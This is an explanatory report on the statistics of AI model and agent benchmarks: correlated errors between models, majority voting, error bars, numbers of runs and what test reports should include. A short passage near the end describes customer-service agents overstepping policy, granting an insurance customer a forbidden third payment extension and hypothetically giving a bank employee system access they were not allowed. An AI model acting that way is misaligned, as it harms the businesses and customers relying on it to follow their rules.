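Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some apparent mistakes also come from flaws in the test. These flaws explained some of the agreement in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), where all 37 models failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions.

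Models' errors still overlap a lot in newer results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user couldn't tell from the vote which one. With 15 models and only a few options, some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

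Chen tested this by removing the options from a set of difficult science questions. In the multiple-choice version, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. All 67 models also failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, and all 18 models in a programming test failed the same 7.9%. The samples were small, so these rates are rough, but they limit the accuracy that choosing among the models' answers could achieve.

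Coding agents also largely solve and fail the same tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of agents submitted up to 2025 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The ten best agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. The top two solved 396 each and 414 together, so each solved only 18 of the 104 tasks the other failed. If their failures had been independent, each would have solved about 82 of them.

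These figures imply a correlation of 0.78 between the two agents' results, which is within the range that Srinivasan and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same agent. The comparison is loose because the agents and tasks were different, but using a second coding agent may reduce the risk little more than running the first one again.

### What a second model adds

The portfolio variance formula applies to a vote among models as it does to stocks, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows. Errors that the models share act like market risk, which buying more stocks can't remove. If each pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, then n models are worth this many independent votes:

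effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy.

| Votes | Same model (ρ = 0.80) | Different models (ρ = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 2.4 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost the same result with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement is useful evidence but doesn't make an answer nearly certain.

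Voting among models of unequal quality often lowers accuracy, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the trio's best member in 9.95% of trios on a test of knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on one about common misconceptions, and 0.61% on one that requires facts from several documents. This comparison is demanding because it identifies the best member in hindsight. A user who doesn't know which model is best may still prefer a vote to picking one at random.

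Voting works better when the models are about equally good. Chen found that three answers from different models of similar accuracy beat three from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses AI judges to check labels for e-commerce data. Its panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing the family was more useful than changing the prompt.

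Users can also choose models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models structure their answers to ordinary chat requests, then picked sets of five whose answers differed most in structure. Under majority vote, these sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable sets. The improvement is modest, and the researchers tested only questions with fixed answers, not agents.

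A second model can check answers instead of voting on them, but shared mistakes also make it a weaker checker. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Running a test or checking the actual records doesn't have this weakness.

### Choosing what to do

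The right choice depends mostly on how much an unnoticed failure costs and whether a cheap, reliable check exists. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of jobs, with an ICC of 0.5. Each run costs $1, and an unnoticed failure costs $50. A person can review a result for $8 or do the job by hand for $20. A second model has the same accuracy and price, and its errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the first model's. Failed attempts do no damage, and the automatic check, where one exists, is free and perfect.

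| Choice | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| Accept one run | $16.00 |
| Vote among five runs | $19.07 |
| Have a person review one run and redo failures | $15.00 |
| Check automatically, with a person redoing failures | $7.00 |
| Check automatically and retry once before using a person | $5.20 |
| Check automatically and try the second model once before using a person | $4.86 |

The automatic check reduces the risk far more than the extra attempt does, and the second model is only slightly better than a retry. If the second model comes from another company, a fault at one provider is also unlikely to affect both.

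Without an automatic check, human review is cheaper than accepting one run only if a hidden failure costs more than about $47. For a restaurant suggestion, one run is enough. At $500 per failure, accepting one run costs an average of $151 per job, while review still costs $15. But if the reviewer misses half of the failures, review costs $19.50 per job in the original example, more than accepting the run unchecked.

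Voting would suit this user only if runs were much cheaper or wrong answers rarely matched. Disagreement between runs can still be a useful warning. The user can send a job to a person when two runs disagree, though this won't catch mistakes the model makes every time.

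## How many runs to make and what to report

Testers put an error bar on an average to show how precisely they measured it. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single run needs to know how much results vary from run to run, which is a different quantity.

### Error bars and spread

The standard error of an average is the typical gap between the measured average and the true one, and it shrinks as testers add tasks. The standard deviation of single results doesn't shrink. For a model with a true success rate of 70% and one run per task:

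| Tasks in the benchmark | Standard error of the average | Standard deviation of one user's single result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 46 points |
| 500 | 2.0 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 46 |

With 5,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3 points, on either side of the average. The traveller with one flight to change still has a 30% chance of failure, though a reader could easily take "70% ± 1.3" to mean that results are steady.

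In three randomized experiments reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that emphasizing the precision of an estimate over the variability of individual outcomes can seriously mislead even experts. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* describes a similar experiment from 2020. People who saw confidence intervals, which describe the average, overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw prediction intervals, which describe individual outcomes.

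A prediction interval is useless for one pass/fail run because it has to include both success and failure. It becomes informative when a user has several requests. Someone who sends 20 varied requests to a model with a 70% success rate can expect between 10 and 18 successes about 97% of the time.

An error bar also needs a label. The author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variation it covers. The KTH agent that averaged 34.4% over ten benchmark runs shows why. Its score could carry any of three error bars:

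- ±1.5 points, the standard deviation of a single benchmark run
- ±0.5 points, the standard error of the ten-run average on the same 500 tasks
- roughly ±1.6 points, the standard error if the 500 tasks stand for a larger population of similar ones

### Standard errors clustered by task

Because repeated runs of one task aren't independent, the tester averages the runs of each task first and calculates the standard error from those N averages:

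standard error = √[Σ (p̂ᵢ − p)² / (N(N − 1))]

For GPT-5.4's 10,140 runs in Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business tasks described earlier, the standard error is 0.5 points if every run is treated as independent and 1.6 if runs are clustered by task. For Claude Opus 5, whose results change less often between runs of the same task, the figures are 0.5 and 1.9.

Tasks can also be related. On a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage made the standard error three times as large. On a set of mathematics questions translated into many languages, clustering by original question nearly doubled it. The 32 test cases in *AgentLens* come from only 16 programming jobs, so they should be treated as 16 clusters. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculation, but the tester still has to decide which tasks belong together.

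### When to add tasks and when to add runs

The variance split described earlier shows what each addition achieves. With N tasks and m runs on each:

variance of the average = between-task variance / N + within-task variance / (N × m)

Adding tasks reduces both terms, while adding runs reduces only the second. For a model with a 70% average and an ICC of 0.5:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
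|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 200 tasks, 2 runs each | 400 | 2.8 |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 200 tasks, 20 runs each | 4,000 | 2.3 |
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 400 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Running 400 tasks once estimates the average on new work as well as running 200 tasks 20 times, with a tenth as many runs. Finding the unstable tasks still takes extra runs, though even five will miss some of them.

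Extra runs help more when a tester compares two models task by task, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out and more of the remaining variation comes from luck between runs. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, two separately calculated averages must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that luck between runs usually adds more variation to such comparisons than the choice of questions does.

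Miller gives a formula for planning a comparison of this kind, with the number of questions and the number of runs as separate inputs. In his example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. In another example, with no run-to-run variation, reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

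### How many runs it takes to compare two models

Suppose two models each complete n benchmark runs, and each model's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs. The average of n scores has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n and standard deviation σ√(2/n).

To limit false alarms to 5%, the tester accepts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, the tester needs δ to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So:

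δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or 9 runs of each model. Detecting 1 point takes 35.3, or 36 runs. Their results for the smallest, median and largest σ in the experiment are:

| True difference | Runs per model, σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
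|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one run of each model and a σ of 1.5, the smallest difference you can reliably detect is 5.9 points. One run of each is enough to show that a model is ten points better, but many announced improvements are much smaller.

The tester has to estimate σ, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, calculates that a standard deviation from eight runs is uncertain by about 27%. If the estimate is 1.5 points, the true value could easily be 1.1 or 1.9, and the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference could be from 5 to 15. Roig also recommends a wider interval for averages over few runs, based on the t-distribution, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78 for five runs.

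Smaller benchmarks need more runs, because σ² is roughly the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks. With a within-task variance of 0.1, a 100-task benchmark has a σ of 3.2 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes 40 runs of each model.

The formula applies only to the tasks in the benchmark. Wang objects to using the spread between benchmark runs as the only error bar, because it leaves out the chance involved in which tasks were included. Suppose that two agents like the KTH one have per-task success rates with a correlation of 0.8. Even with unlimited runs on the same 500 tasks, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1 point as an estimate of the difference on other tasks. With 36 runs, a tester can show that one agent is a point better on this benchmark, but not that it will be better on a user's work.

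### What to report, in order

A report can start with what most readers need and leave the details for repeating the test until last:

1. The average success rate, with the number of tasks and a 95% interval clustered by task.
2. How many tasks the model always, sometimes and never solved, and in how many runs. Extra runs move tasks into the "sometimes" group, so counts from five runs and from 20 aren't comparable.
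3. Pass^k at a stated k that suits the intended use, and the formula behind it.
4. Results for each field of work, with their own intervals.
5. A tail measure such as CVaR, if the testers can put a loss on each failure. Otherwise, a list of the severe failures and the number of runs that the testers searched for them.
6. The average cost of a run, including failed ones, and its spread, such as the median and the 95th percentile.
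7. The model version, provider, settings, agent software and dates, and how the testers treated technical errors.

The spread of costs matters for the same reason as the spread of results. If an agent costs $0.10 in 95 runs out of 100 and $5 in the other five, no single run costs the average of about $0.35.

Finding severe failures usually means reading the records of what the agent did. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how to automate this with an AI auditor that checks each full transcript against a list of rules, quotes the evidence for every violation and rates its severity. On the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

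### A worked report on two models

Li and colleagues publish enough about Thinkingbox to fill in most of this report for its two highest-scoring models.

| Item | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over 507 tasks (95% interval) | 66.5% (62.8–70.2) | 65.4% (62.2–68.5) |
| Tasks solved in all, some and none of 20 runs | 241, 160, 106 | 128, 334, 45 |
| Pass^20, from the counts (95% interval) | 47.5% (43–52) | 25.2% (21–29) |
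| Best field | Retail, 80.7% | Retail, 76.3% |
| Worst field | Travel booking, 50.0% | Consulting support, 54.6% |
| Tail measure or severe failures | Blank | Blank |
| Average cost per run | $0.32 | $0.09 |
| Spread of cost per run | Blank | Blank |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 1.0 | Medium reasoning effort, temperature 1.0 |
| Dates of the runs | Blank | Blank |
| Runs lost to technical errors | Blank | Blank |

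The first line is close to a tie. The difference is 1.1 points, and the two published intervals imply a margin of error of about 4.9 points. A task-by-task comparison would probably narrow the margin, but a buyer who saw only the averages would have little reason to prefer either model. The models differ clearly on the second line, where the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved in every run is nearly twice the other model's.

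By Li and colleagues' estimates, two GPT-5.4 runs cost about $0.17, roughly half as much as one Claude Opus 5 run. The estimates are based on token use and the cheapest suitable prices on September 20, 2026, and leave out the simulated customer and any damage from failures. If a company can check the result and undo a failed attempt, GPT-5.4 would succeed about 75% of the time with up to two tries. A company that can't check the result has good reason to pay more for Claude Opus 5.

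The blank line for severe failures is the most serious gap. Li and colleagues do classify failures, attributing 96% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 90% of GPT-5.4's to tool errors or failed lookups from which the agent didn't recover. But they give each failed run only one label and check for tool errors first, so a run with an unresolved error and a refund to the wrong customer would count as a tool error.

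The published examples suggest how much the harm could vary. In one, an agent read that an insurance customer had already received two payment extensions in a year, the maximum allowed, then granted a third on an overdue bill of $210. That would probably cost the insurer little. An agent that gave a bank employee access to systems they weren't allowed to use would get the same failing mark from the grader.

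### How reports go wrong

The simplest error is to present the best of several attempts as the result of one. *The test your agent never took*, a blog post by LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, reports scores of 70.6% and 72.8% for two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on 500 software-repair tasks. The model passed 66.4% of the tasks both times and 77.0% at least once, so "77%" would be accurate only as a pass@2 figure. Some agents make several attempts internally and choose one, which is fair if the report includes the cost of every attempt and the agent chooses without the benchmark's own grader, which a user won't have.

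A developer can also run a benchmark several times and publish only the best run. In the KTH experiment, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten runs with one set of agent software, but its best run scored 26.4%. If σ is 1.5 points, the best of five runs is on average 1.7 points above the true score, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above it. The published score is real, so readers can't detect this selection unless the developer publishes every run. Deciding on the number of runs in advance prevents it.

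Repeating only the failed tasks has a similar effect, because the score can then rise but never fall.

Comparing many models creates misleading results even when researchers don't select which runs to report. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still find about eight "significant" differences on average. *evalci* corrects for this by adjusting the results for every pair, including pairs a researcher might not have planned to mention.

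Differences between estimators are harder to notice. For GPT-5.4's pass^20, Li and colleagues published a biased estimate of 30.62%, while the LayerLens post gives 25.25%, which follows from the counts. Someone who took one model's figure from each source could find a five-point difference between two identical models.

Faulty tasks can distort every result in the report. According to Princeton University's public leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. If no agent could pass a faulty task, the highest possible score would be 52%. The most accurate agent scored 58.8%, so it evidently passed some of the faulty tasks.

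If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that handles the task correctly every time is counted as never solving it and also looks overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed the faulty tasks, agents' scores for predicting their own success improved almost universally. Testers should therefore inspect the tasks that every model fails and remove any faulty ones for all models.

Whether an outage counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined. Li and colleagues counted technical errors as failures in Thinkingbox, after retrying some kinds of failed request up to five times. In a separate programming test, they reran attempts that connection failures had interrupted. Either choice can be reasonable, because a crash leaves the user without a result but reveals little about the model's ability.

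Counting technical errors as failures lowers pass^k much more than the average. In a sample of 9,157 Thinkingbox conversations from 15 sets of runs, 63 (0.7%) ended in technical errors. At that rate, errors would lower a perfect average by less than a point, but about 13% of otherwise perfect 20-run records would contain at least one failure. A report can avoid this problem by giving two scores, one for all attempted runs and one for completed runs.

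### Is the extra testing worth the cost?

Bjarnason and colleagues, whose own experiment used about 3,500 hours of computing on specialised chips, acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups. But they argue that making decisions based on noise is a greater burden in the long run. That is plausible for a laboratory choosing a research direction, but less so for a small firm choosing between two cheap models.

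The cost of repeated runs varies enormously between models. All 20 runs of Thinkingbox cost an estimated $870 for GPT-5.4, $3,206 for Claude Opus 5 and $36,803 for o3-pro, an older model. Five runs would cost about $220, $800 and $9,200 respectively. For most of the models, repeated runs cost little compared with the wages of the people who design and check the tasks.

A tester on a tight budget gains most from the second run. In LayerLens' example, 53 of the 500 tasks changed result between the first and second runs, which implies an ICC of about 0.74. LayerLens cautions that timeouts or faulty tests may have caused some of the changes. The 95% interval for the share of tasks that change is about 8% to 13%, which is narrow enough to show whether a model is more like A or B. If a second full run is too expensive, the tester can repeat a random sample of the tasks.

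Extra runs aren't always worthwhile. A user doesn't need nine runs to confirm a 15-point lead on work like their own, and a user who reviews every result may care little about pass^20, the chance that all 20 runs succeed. Someone about to automate a payment process has much more to lose by skipping the extra runs.

### Do more numbers confuse readers?

Princeton's leaderboard lists 18 figures for each agent, including an overall reliability score that ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 on the original airline tasks. A shop manager would struggle to work out what a score of 0.80 means for the next day's refunds.

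Experiments with confidence intervals show that leaving out the spread also confuses people, so it is better to choose figures that readers can use. Readers can understand "Of 507 tasks, the model completed 241 every time, 160 sometimes and 106 never" without training in statistics. A summary could give that sentence, the average and the worst failure found, and leave the rest to an appendix. A fixed format would also make it harder for developers to publish only the measures on which their model does well.

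### What testers report now

In the broadest survey, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues narrowed 46,114 articles from leading conferences to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and had 29 experts review those. Only 16.0% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that this doesn't make every reported difference noise, because some may be far too large to be luck. The articles date from 2018 to 2024, so the 16.0% figure is a poor guide to practice in late 2026.

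In the same review, only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling to choose any of their tasks. The usual standard error assumes random sampling, so even a correctly calculated interval may be too narrow for a user whose work differs from the benchmark's tasks.

According to Bjarnason and colleagues, single runs are standard in agent papers, model releases and community leaderboards. There are exceptions. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, although Miller argued that some were too narrow because they were calculated as if related questions were independent. Artificial Analysis repeats many of its tests, and Princeton's leaderboard shows consistency next to accuracy, but neither gives users the full report described above.

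The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which may change how testers run and report them. According to a comment from Princeton researchers, the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it suggests that testers consider publishing results for individual tasks. The researchers, who use five runs per task, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want reports to include the variance of each task's results, the worst outcomes, and a warning against treating a single run as proof of reliable performance.

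METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports the shorter length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is closer to what someone relying on an agent needs. But both horizons average over tasks, so a user with one recurring job still can't tell from them whether the model is more like A or B.
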